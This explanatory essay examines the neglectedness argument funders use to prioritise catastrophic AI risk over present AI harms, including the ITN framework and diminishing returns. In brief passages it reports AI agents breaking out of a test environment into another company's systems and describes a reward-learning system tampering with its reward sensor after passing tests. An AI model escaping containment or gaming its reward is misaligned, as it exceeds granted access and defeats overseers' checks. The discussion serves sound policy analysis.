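# Neglectedness as an argument for funding catastrophic AI risk research over work on present harms

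## The funders, their critics and what they disagree about

Since 2015, a few philanthropic funders have paid for research on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe. Critics ask why the money does not go to work on the harm AI systems already cause. The funders usually cite neglectedness. They argue that governments, companies and other foundations put few resources into work on catastrophic risk, so an extra dollar can do more good there than in a field with many backers.

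The *Washington Post* reported on the dispute in July 2023, in an article about student AI safety groups. "The conversation is just hijacked," said Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru and other AI ethicists argued that talk of rogue AI drew attention away from existing harms, such as mortgage algorithms that discriminate by race and AI models that companies build from artists' work without paying for it. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, the largest of the funders, agreed that harms like algorithmic racism deserve a robust response. But he said the theoretical risks "were not garnering sufficient attention from others", partly because people thought them speculative. He compared them to pandemics, which Open Philanthropy had also worked on when they still seemed theoretical.

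Levine added that both kinds of problem arise because AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. This fits the mortgage case better than the artists' case. A lender presumably does not intend to discriminate, so a biased loan model is not doing what the lender wanted. But a company that trains a model on unpaid artists' pictures gets the model it wanted, so research on making AI do what its developers intend would not address that harm.

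### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as part of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities to donors. By Open Philanthropy's account, GiveWell set up an arm named GiveWell Labs in 2011 to look at giving opportunities in any field. GiveWell's partner in this work was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partners adopted the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. According to GiveWell (2017), the project became independent in June 2017.

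The money still came overwhelmingly from one couple. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and for most of its history Open Philanthropy operated "primarily as outsourced staff" for it, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because its leaders wanted to work with many more donors, but outsiders tended to treat it and Good Ventures as the same thing. The word "open" was also out of date. In 2014 it referred partly to an unusual level of transparency, such as publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, which proved hard to keep up as the organisation grew.

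Coefficient Giving funds more than a dozen causes, including AI, malaria vaccines and farm animal welfare. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it made its first AI safety grants in 2015, a year before Holden Karnofsky, then its head, made the subject a priority. Coefficient soon became the main grantmaker in the field, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

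Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, uses a different process to decide what to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators judged that year's applicants for him. For each applicant, every evaluator specified how much value more money would add at each level of funding. Tallinn specified how much to defer to each evaluator, and software combined his judgments with theirs. He could then make final adjustments. The round produced recommendations totaling $34.33 million.

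Longview Philanthropy's main work is advising donors who give over $1 million a year. It concentrates on advanced AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. It also runs a pooled fund for AI, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Fund* page.

Much of this giving is based on the reasoning of effective altruism, a movement that a group of Oxford academics named in 2011. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines it as a philosophy of combining compassion with evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of helping others. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes this definition out of fairness before attacking the movement. Its early members urged graduates to take well-paid jobs and give the money to causes such as mosquito nets against malaria.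 Over time the movement came to prioritize AI more and global poverty less. Some members had adopted longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive now. On that view, a risk of human extinction outweighs almost anything else.

Effective altruists also judge a grant by asking what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, a researcher funded to study a question that ten other teams are already studying. If Alice stopped, the other teams might well find the same result, so the grant may achieve little however good her work is. By the same logic, grants look better in neglected areas, where hardly anyone else is working.

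The movement's name has since become a liability, partly because Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was among its largest donors. In a September 2026 interview, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, conceded that the name "definitely has a lot of baggage" but defended the goal behind it (TNW, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026).

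### What the grants pay for in universities

Much of the early money went into training and recruiting people. The *Washington Post* reported that Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to the epidemiologist Steve Luby and to Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change, who used it to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. The initiative supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group. A separate fellowship paid undergraduate organisers up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and their groups could claim up to $100,000 a year in expenses. Within about eighteen months, AI safety groups had appeared on some 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many of them led by fellowship recipients. The groups teach machine learning and help members find jobs at AI start-ups and safety nonprofits.

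According to Campos and Schiff, the funders emphasised training because, when they started, the subject had no university programmes and no credentials by which to judge applicants. The funders paid for online courses, fellowships and schemes such as SERI MATS, a six-month programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. They also supported academic centres, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The university grants in Tallinn's 2025 round are more conventional. They include $311,000 for an AI governance initiative at Oxford and $101,000 for a group at Toronto that works on language models and safety.

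Edwards had mixed feelings about what this money had paid for. The students' ideas circulated on online forums where readers' comments took the place of peer review, and he described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." To protect the group's reputation, the student who founded Stanford's AI alignment group had planned to avoid approaching professors who did not share the group's outlook.

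These grants are in slight tension with the argument that justified them, because their purpose is to make the subject less neglected. A critic who sees 20 campus groups form in a year and a half may reasonably doubt that it is still neglected. Whether it is depends on how much everyone spends on catastrophic AI risk and on present harms, and neither Gebru nor Levine gave those totals in the article.

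### Two kinds of harm and two research communities

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on a global scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI system to make a biological weapon, or an AI system might pursue a goal of its own in a way that nobody can stop.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed, 2023) mentions people who lost their state benefits because of errors, and refugees who were denied asylum because their spoken testimony was mistranslated.

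People often call catastrophic AI risks "long-term" and present harms "near-term", but the labels mislead. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI systems may do significant damage within a decade, if they have not done so already. An incident in July 2026 bore out the second point, at least on a small scale, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. TNW notes that one of the two outside groups OpenAI called in to investigate was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

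A research community formed around each kind of harm. The one that studies catastrophic risk is called AI safety, or AI alignment, after the problem of making a system's goals match what people want. Campos and Schiff trace it to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the latter in 2000 to speed up AI development, and it turned to AI's dangers in 2005. Members of the community tended to see the risk as a technical problem, and many joined through effective altruism and related online forums.

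The AI ethics community, whose members also speak of fairness, accountability and transparency, grew out of computing ethics, the social study of science and research on algorithmic bias. Its researchers more often trace harms to social prejudices and inequalities that AI systems reproduce and enlarge. Gebru belongs to this community. She founded her own research institute after Google, according to Campos and Schiff, pushed her to resign in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models.

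Bristow and colleagues warn that these portraits are stereotypes and that many people fit neither. A good deal of work also addresses the concerns of both communities. Campos and Schiff list privacy, manipulation, misinformation, job losses and the independent auditing of AI systems among the concerns that the two may share. An auditor who can find out why a model reached a decision is useful both to a rejected mortgage applicant and to someone who fears that a future model will deceive its developers.

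How much Tallinn's fund spends on fairness depends on how its grants are classified. In 2025 its Fairness Track, which had three evaluators of its own, recommended $1.8 million in grants, about 5 percent of the total and less than the fund had expected. Of that, $170,000 went to a Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, which no other track chose to support. Applications that named fairness as an aim, alone or together with freedom (the theme of another track), received about $14.3 million, or some 42 percent. Either figure is defensible, though the larger one probably overstates the fund's interest in present harms, because applicants flagged their own proposals and a flag put a proposal in front of more evaluators.

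### Three questions inside one quarrel

Much of the dispute comes from disagreement over whether the risk is real, which Bristow and colleagues regard as arguably one of the root differences. People in AI safety generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond human control, while people in AI ethics put the probability for the foreseeable future at close to zero. Doubting the risk does not necessarily mean opposing the research, however. In 2023, Edwards thought that an AI takeover of the world's computers was "not happening", because too many humans would remain involved for another 20 or 30 years, but after the release of ChatGPT he still thought there should be room to work on AI safety.

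People who believe in the risk can still think that governments, which answer to voters, or the companies that create the danger should pay for the research instead of private donors. In the 2026 interview, Berger answered that governments move too slowly and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Levine's remark about insufficient attention is another reason for a donor to step in where others have not. But two donors could agree on the size of the risk and on how few people study it, and still spend their money differently. Bristow and colleagues observe that the AI safety and AI ethics communities differ in values whatever probability they assign to catastrophe. AI safety research mostly reflects a concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

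Gebru complained instead about the effect on other work. Saying that catastrophic risk has hijacked the conversation means that money or attention for one subject has reduced what another receives. This is a claim about cause and effect, and its truth does not depend on how dangerous AI is. Bristow and colleagues list among the points in dispute how far resources are zero-sum, meaning how far one side's gain is the other's loss.

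Levine's reply did not contradict Gebru, because catastrophic risk may have had too little attention in 2016 and the effort to correct this may also have taken attention from mortgage algorithms by 2023. Levine used the past tense, and by the time the article appeared, catastrophic risk had prominent advocates. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent AI researchers, had left Google citing the dangers of AI, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A funder using Levine's argument to justify a new grant would have needed evidence of neglect more recent than 2016.

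## The grantmakers' argument, premise by premise

Levine gave the *Washington Post* a one-line version of an argument that Open Philanthropy had been making since 2015. The fullest statement is Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 blog post explaining why AI would take up more of the senior staff's time that year than any other cause. Other pieces are in interviews, strategy pages and calls for proposals from the following decade. Put together, with the comparison to present harms spelled out, they come to this:

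1. A donor should give where the next dollar does the most good.
2. Other things equal, the next dollar does more good where others spend little.
3. Others spent little on catastrophic AI risk, for reasons unrelated to its importance.
4. Present harms received more from others, or could expect to.
5. Paying for work on catastrophic risk does not set back work on present harms.

If all five hold, a donor who has to choose should pay for research on catastrophic risk.

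Open Philanthropy states premises 1 and 2 as general policy, and its staff have argued for premise 3 at length. Premise 4 appears only in passing. The funders leave premise 5, the one Gebru denies, almost entirely implicit, probably because Open Philanthropy never saw itself as choosing between work on rogue AI and work on biased mortgage algorithms. In 2016 Karnofsky was comparing AI risk with the organisation's other causes, such as immigration policy.

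### The next dollar

Premise 1 is ordinary economics applied to charity. Emily Oehlsen's *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024) illustrates it with a grantmaker who wants to save children's lives and can pay for malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa or cancer treatment in the United States. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, and a year of preventive medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child. Cancer killed about 7,400 people of that age in all high-income countries, and treating it costs more, so the grantmaker should start with malaria. But as the cheapest opportunities run out, each further dollar saves fewer lives. Once a dollar spent on malaria saves no more children than a dollar spent on cancer, the grantmaker should fund both.

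Marginal impact, the good done by the next dollar, is what matters in this example, and it falls as spending rises because of diminishing returns. Premise 2 follows because a new donor's dollar does less good if other donors have already funded the best opportunities. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving therefore prefers causes that get less attention from donors, businesses and governments, "where each dollar tends to go even further". The policy had a narrower emphasis in 2018, when Open Philanthropy, in *Cause Selection*, looked for causes that got less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists". A funder who interprets neglectedness that way could call a problem neglected even while companies were spending heavily on it.

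Oehlsen, who was Open Philanthropy's managing director, treats neglectedness as a stand-in for cost-effectiveness, useful where staff cannot estimate cost-effectiveness directly. Its accuracy depends on how quickly returns diminish. Oehlsen was writing about health and development grants, for which staff can often estimate effects on lives and incomes. Nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI grant prevents, so grantmakers have to rely more on neglectedness when they fund AI work.

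### The stakes behind "other things equal"

Other things are seldom equal, so neglectedness alone is not enough to justify funding a problem. Presumably few foundations fund research on hiccups, for example, but nobody takes this as a reason to start. Karnofsky applied neglectedness as one of three criteria, along with importance, meaning how much good a success would do, and tractability, meaning how readily funding leads to progress.

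His case for importance rested on transformative AI, his term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought it had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. He expected its effects to be good on the whole, but thought that misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe. He believed the stakes were high enough, compared with those of any American policy issue Open Philanthropy had taken up, to more than make up for the low probability. This is an expected value argument, which weights each outcome by its probability. If money reduces both equally well, a problem with a one-in-ten chance of arising has to be more than ten times as bad as a certain one to deserve priority.

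Karnofsky was tentative about parts of this. He thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely because he expected people to take precautions, and he said he might change his mind significantly within a year. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe close to zero, as many people in AI ethics do, can accept everything he wrote about neglect and still reject his conclusion.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and research on such a distant technology could easily be a waste. Conversations with researchers persuaded him that they could already study some of the problems. One is that a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and might do so only after passing its tests. In Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* (2019),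 Luke Muehlhauser, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, applied the same three criteria. He said the organisation had judged AI very important and mostly neglected by other funders, but was much less certain that it could make a difference.

The same article gives an example of Open Philanthropy using neglectedness to choose between causes it considered important. The reporter asked why it had not made climate change an early priority. A spokesman replied that climate change was a major issue, but that others had stood out as more neglected and tractable.

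Coefficient Giving says that over the last decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance, and that a cause "doesn't need to be neglected" to qualify. A large enough risk could therefore justify grants even in a crowded field, but the funder could then no longer answer its critics by citing neglectedness.

### Who else was paying

Open Philanthropy first looked at other funders in a 2015 investigation that shares its title with Karnofsky's post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, to distribute to researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had taken in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a yearly budget of about $1 million. The remaining organisations were too new to have figures. When the Future of Life Institute invited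 applications for Musk's money, it received about 300, asking for nearly $100 million in total. This indicates that many researchers were willing to do the work, but it is weak evidence that their projects deserved funding.

A year later, Karnofsky reviewed the possible funders again. Musk had turned his attention and significant funding to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Some government funders were interested but seemed to operate "under heavy constraints". Individual donors were giving less or concentrating on different parts of the problem. Mainstream AI researchers had little professional incentive to study AI's risks. Karnofsky concluded that the cause was "highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists".

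OpenAI makes this verdict harder to assess. Campos and Schiff put the founding donations from Musk and others at $1 billion, far more than philanthropists had previously given to the field. OpenAI wanted to build advanced AI as well as make it safe, so the size of the funding gap in 2016 depends on how much of that money one counts as safety spending. Karnofsky called the case for neglect fairly strong but open to plenty of doubt, because well-funded companies might pursue every useful line of research and make Open Philanthropy's grants unnecessary.

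Daniel Dewey, who was in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that few other funders had joined in the year since, though he had thought rising interest in AI might well crowd the field. By 2019 Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million, half of it in one grant to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Inside Philanthropy also cited a *Chronicle of Philanthropy* count of about $583 million in AI-related donations since 2015. That total apparently includes gifts to expand AI research in universities, so it is a poor guide to spending on catastrophic risk. AI as a subject clearly did not lack donors, but Muehlhauser was referring to neglect of its long-term dangers.

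### Why companies and governments might pay too little

Other funders may spend little on a cause because they looked at it and found nothing worth funding. Premise 3 therefore needs an explanation of why they stayed away, and Berger and Oehlsen offer one in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* (2025).

The grantmakers describe protection from an AI catastrophe as a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. If one company makes its systems safer, its competitors' customers and people who never use AI also benefit, so the company has less reason to pay for the research than society as a whole does. Competition reduces the incentive further, because researchers who are protecting a model from theft, for example, have less time to make the next model more capable. According to Berger and Oehlsen, many current and former employees of the leading companies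 would prefer to go more slowly but feel trapped in a race, because they believe other companies are speeding ahead anyway. Something similar happened with chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that depleted the ozone layer. No company or country had an incentive to give them up alone, so governments had to act.

Governments could in principle pay for the safety research that companies do not. But AI has developed faster than institutions can respond (the "pacing problem"), and politicians have little to gain by responding. Flood survivors lobby for better defences, but an AI catastrophe would be global and has never happened, so no large group of voters demands protection from it. In the 2019 interview, Muehlhauser also noted that governments have little incentive to prioritise dangers beyond the next few elections. Policymakers also found it hard to understand what the threats might look like,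 which was a large part of the reason for the Georgetown grant.

This is plausible economics, and it explains why safety research would get less money than it should. It doesn't show how much less, since a public good can receive billions and still be underfunded. It also applies to many present harms about as well as to catastrophic risk. Most of the harm from a lender's biased mortgage model falls on other people, as does most of the harm from a company's unsafe model. Berger and Oehlsen write that the world's poorest people are neglected because they have little money and cannot vote in wealthy countries. The same is true of many refugees who lose an asylum case because of a mistranslation.

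Around the end of 2020, Muehlhauser wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that relatively few people working on AI governance shared his organisation's focus on transformative AI, "for understandable reasons". He said the issues were speculative and lay beyond most organisations' planning horizons, and that it might be impossible to forecast them or make progress on them until later. A short planning horizon has nothing to do with how much a problem matters, so that reason supports premise 3. The doubt about progress is harder to reconcile with the grantmakers' argument, because early money can achieve nothing even on a very important problem, in which case the other funders were right to wait.

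### Bets that usually fail

Open Philanthropy's answer was that a foundation can take the risk of being wrong. In 2016 it said it was open to supporting work more than 90 percent likely to fail, provided that success would do enough good. In its example, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000.

Governments have to justify such bets to voters and companies have to satisfy shareholders, but a foundation answers to neither and can wait decades for a result. Coefficient Giving adds in *Hits-Based Giving* that an idea with strong evidence and expert agreement behind it probably has funding already, so neglected ideas tend to be risky. It also concedes that its own estimates are more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, which is a reason to prefer safer grants.

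Grantmakers' favourite precedents come from medicine and farming. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment avoided it. Successes are easier to remember than failures, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its examples might suffer from survivorship bias.

Muehlhauser's precedent for technology policy concerns the Soviet nuclear arsenal. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on its weapons. Members of the task force briefed two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that year to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle them. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. But according to a footnote in the governance post, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar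 scheme when they heard the briefing, so the foundations' money may have made less difference than it seems. The danger in 1991 was also obvious, unlike that of transformative AI in 2016.

AI risk called for slower work. Dewey wanted to build a field of specialists so that, if transformative AI arrived, people who had spent years on the problem would be ready to advise on it. Universities already had machine learning researchers with the right skills for the technical problems, and grants could bring in their students. Dewey could find no comparable base for work on government strategy, and admitted that his organisation was not sure how to build that field. Because fields take so long to grow, Karnofsky considered a 20-year horizon urgent by a philanthropist's standards.

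The case for risky grants weakens quickly if a grant can do harm. Open Philanthropy illustrated this with invented numbers. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

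Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is a disputed case. According to Campos and Schiff, some people in the field think it helped speed up AI and so increased the danger. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's approach to safety.

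### The missing comparison with present harms

The nearest thing to premise 4 in Karnofsky's post is a remark about automation, which he feared could worsen inequality and many people's job prospects. He gave this less attention than misuse and accidents because it would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond, because the damage would be less extreme, and because it was "somewhat less neglected". He offered no figures for the last point. He was also writing about future unemployment rather than a present harm such as an algorithm turning down a loan.

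Karnofsky also mentioned surveillance and policing, but there he argued from the stakes. He thought most of AI's importance as a cause came from the possibility of transformative AI. On this reasoning, present harms would rank lower even if nobody else were funding work on them, so his argument doesn't depend on premise 4. But a funder who cites neglectedness to turn down work on present harms does rely on that premise.

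Some outside evidence supports the premise. Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics has had "unusual success" in winning policy attention for such a new field, and that government documents on AI strategy very commonly include large sections on ethics. But a section in a strategy document is not funding, and it does little for someone who has wrongly lost their benefits. Oehlsen's definition of neglectedness also covers the attention a problem is likely to get in future if Open Philanthropy stays out. That supports premise 4 a little, because present harms have victims who can draw attention to them by going to court or to a newspaper.

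The funders have not supplied figures that compare spending on catastrophic AI risk with spending on present harms. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors, Open Philanthropy estimated that climate change received about 20 times as much philanthropic money as AI safety. The comparison fairly shows that donors treat two large risks differently, but a donor choosing between AI safety and algorithmic discrimination would need a figure for work on discrimination, which the appeal does not give.

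On premise 5, the funders claim that their grants may also help with present harms. The 2015 investigation suggested that much of the research might overlap with work on surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment, and could be useful there even if it never affected the long term. Karnofsky called this a potential benefit of the cause. By 2020 Open Philanthropy expected much of its governance money to go to "more immediate, tractable issues", whether or not the grantee cared about transformative AI. One early grant went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

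The work had to have a decent chance, however, of improving the outcome of transformative AI. A later call for governance proposals, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, rules out work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks. A database of AI incidents could qualify, and it might also be useful to someone studying biased loan decisions. A project to reduce that bias would presumably qualify only if it also bore on catastrophic risks.

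Overlap of this kind is not enough to establish premise 5. A method for inspecting models might help both research communities even as journalists, legislators and graduate students turn from one to the other. Karnofsky took seriously the risk that his grants would do harm by encouraging talk of AI risk, which he worried would produce exaggerated media coverage, lead to premature regulation and make AI researchers hostile to the subject. He did not list the possibility that it would draw attention away from people AI was already harming. In 2016, with so few people working on catastrophic risk, this may have seemed too remote to mention.

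A nonprofit that studies algorithmic bias competes for grants, staff and press coverage with other groups that study the dangers of AI. Berger and Oehlsen's organisation, which had given $330 million by 2023, is a very large funder among those groups, so it might displace some of their work. Berger and Oehlsen describe it as very small relative to AI funding, research and policy as a whole, but that total includes the industry's spending on building AI, which the nonprofit is not competing for.

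## What neglectedness measures and when it predicts more good per dollar

Premise 2 of the grantmakers' argument is that, other things equal, the next dollar does more good where others spend little. Some people who call a problem neglected mean that others spend little on it, which a donor can check by adding up the spending. Some mean that others spend too little, and some mean that others care too little about the results. A donor with good evidence for one of these claims may have none for the other two.

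### Three meanings of "neglected"

In the plainest sense, a problem is neglected if it receives few resources. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people choosing which problem to work on, measures neglectedness by how many people or dollars already go towards solving a problem. By its figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming. That makes factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected, though the figures do not show how much either problem should get.

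A problem is underfunded if it gets less money than it should. Levine made this kind of claim when he told the *Washington Post* that theoretical AI risks had not been getting sufficient attention. To support it, a funder needs some idea of how much would be sufficient. Research on hiccups, for instance, may already have enough funding.

People also call a problem neglected when they value solving it more than others do. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) analyzes this kind of value conflict. Suppose the last dollar spent on each cause does the same amount of good by society's standards, because money would move to any cause that offered more. A donor who cares ten times as much as society about animal suffering then gets ten times as much value, by the donor's own standards, from a dollar spent on preventing it, and the same holds for any other multiple.

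The K in this argument compares the donor with the marginal funder, who cares least about the cause but still finds it worth supporting. It also applies only to projects that others were almost willing to fund. As 80,000 Hours points out, a project that nobody else seriously considers could be arbitrarily bad.

An argument can easily start with one of these meanings and end with another. Suppose a grantmaker says that only a few million dollars a year go to research on catastrophic AI risk, that the risk is therefore neglected, and that society should stop neglecting it. The first claim is about how much is spent, but the conclusion assumes that this amount is too little, which spending figures alone cannot establish.

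Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours both discuss how little support a cause gets alongside whether it deserves more. Coefficient Giving says it prefers causes that others overlook, then asks whether parts of a cause "receive little support relative to their importance". 80,000 Hours starts by counting people and dollars, but warns that a low count is a good sign only if others neglect the problem "for bad reasons", such as not valuing the results. It thinks society greatly undervalues future generations. Because 80,000 Hours presents these steps separately, a reader who disagrees about future generations can still accept the count.

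Longtermists' values do differ from those of most other funders, but much of the disagreement about AI is over whether a catastrophe is likely. The argument about K does not apply to that disagreement. Caring more about animals than other donors do is not a mistake, but a donor who thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely as others do may simply be wrong, in which case the extra value they expect from their funding does not exist.

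### Multiplying the three factors

Karnofsky used importance, tractability and neglectedness as informal criteria. 80,000 Hours, working with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, turned them into quantities that multiply. This is the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework in its numerical form:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
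- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying these fractions gives the good done per extra dollar, because the other terms cancel. "Percentage of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first fraction and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels in the same way between the second and third.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that eliminating 1 percent of a disease would add 10,000 years of healthy life, and that each 1 percent increase in spending would eliminate 0.02 percent of the disease. If the world spends $10 million a year on the disease, a 1 percent increase costs $100,000 and adds 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 healthy years, at $500 each. If the world spent $1 billion a year, a 1 percent increase would cost $10 million, and the same 200 years would cost $50,000 each.

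80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying quantities. A cause that receives $10 million a year gets eight points for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion gets four. The organisation is reasonably confident in a difference of four or more points in the total score and treats a difference of three or fewer as a close call. It does not believe the most extreme results, which imply that working on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as working on others.

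### What a hundredfold difference in spending is worth

The disease example assumed that a 1 percent increase in spending achieves the same amount however much the world already spends. This is the logarithmic model of diminishing returns. If r is yearly spending, the total benefit is

benefit = k × ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm and k combines importance with tractability. The benefit of the next dollar is the slope of this curve, k/r. Each doubling of spending adds the same amount, about 0.69k, whether it takes a cause from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

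Take two causes with the same k, a small one that receives $10 million a year and a large one that receives $1 billion.

| Extra spending | Benefit in the small cause | Benefit in the large cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | k/10 million | k/1 billion | 100 |
| $1 million | 0.095k | 0.001k | about 95 |
| $100 million | 2.4k | 0.095k | about 25 |

The next dollar does 100 times as much good in the small cause. A funder spending $100 million there gets a smaller advantage per dollar, because its own spending makes the cause less neglected.

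In premise 2, "other things equal" means equal k. The next dollar does more good in the large cause if its k is over 100 times that of the small one. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is a thousand times less likely than Karnofsky did should assign the research a k about a thousand times smaller, more than enough to outweigh a hundredfold difference in spending. If instead the large cause has ten times the k, a donor should fund the small one until it receives $100 million a year. The next dollar then does equal good in both, and further money should be split between them in proportion to k.

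In this sense, a cause is underfunded if its share of spending is smaller than its share of k. If the large cause has 100 times the k of the small one, neither is underfunded when the large cause receives $1 billion and the small one $10 million. The small cause is still 100 times more neglected, but a donor would do no more good by choosing it.

The calculation changes again when a donor's values differ from society's. Suppose society has divided its money in those proportions, and a donor values the small cause's results ten times as highly as society does. For that donor, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the small cause as in the large one. The hundredfold difference in spending adds no further advantage, because it reflects society's lower estimate of k. If the donor valued both causes as society does, the small cause would have no advantage. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor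 of marginal impact* makes the general point that the link between low funding and marginal impact weakens as other funders' values come closer to the donor's own.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

In an essay published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt derived the logarithmic pattern by assuming that a research field contains many separate problems, which take anywhere from a few days to many years to solve. He also assumed that about as many take between 10 and 100 days as take between 100 and 1,000, and that the harder ones are no more valuable on average. If researchers start with the easiest, the second group takes about ten times as much work as the first and yields about the same benefit. Every tenfold increase in total work therefore produces roughly equal progress.

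Researchers often can't tell in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field in which they work on every problem at once. With 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, going from 1,000 units of work to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 in the logarithmic model. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. The value fell less than the logarithmic model predicts because the researchers had fewer problems left to divide their effort between. Real fields tend to produce new questions as they grow, so this may be a quirk of the model.

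Some evidence also comes from outside the model. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites data on drug approvals, on industrial costs as producers gain experience, and on the history of research progress. 80,000 Hours likewise considers logarithmic returns the most likely pattern.

How much neglectedness matters depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish as spending grows. If benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, the next dollar does one-hundredth as much good in a cause with 100 times the money of an otherwise similar one. If benefit grows with the square root of spending, it does one-tenth as much. If returns do not diminish at all, other people's spending makes no difference to how much good the next dollar does. Returns may also diminish more slowly for a large problem, because there is more to do. Analysts who divide by total spending are assuming a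 particular rate of diminishing returns, often without saying so.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others. The first exception may apply to catastrophic AI risk, since research on it was in its early years when Karnofsky called it highly neglected in 2016. The second would apply if the danger comes down to a single unsolved problem, how to give a powerful system the goals people want it to have.

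### If the factors are known, is neglectedness redundant?

Some effective altruists argue that donors who can directly estimate what a grant would achieve should do so instead of using the formula. The formula's factors multiply to give the good done per extra dollar, so anyone who knows all of them already knows what another $1 million would achieve. They can choose on that basis without separately considering how much others have spent. On this view, neglectedness is one of several influences on how much a grant achieves, along with political opposition and the number of people who must cooperate. Estimating the result directly also avoids having to assume that returns diminish.

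Oehlsen's comparison of malaria with childhood cancer looked at how many children each dollar saved, so it didn't require an estimate of the world's total spending on malaria. If treating cancer had saved more children per dollar, it would not have mattered which disease had fewer donors.

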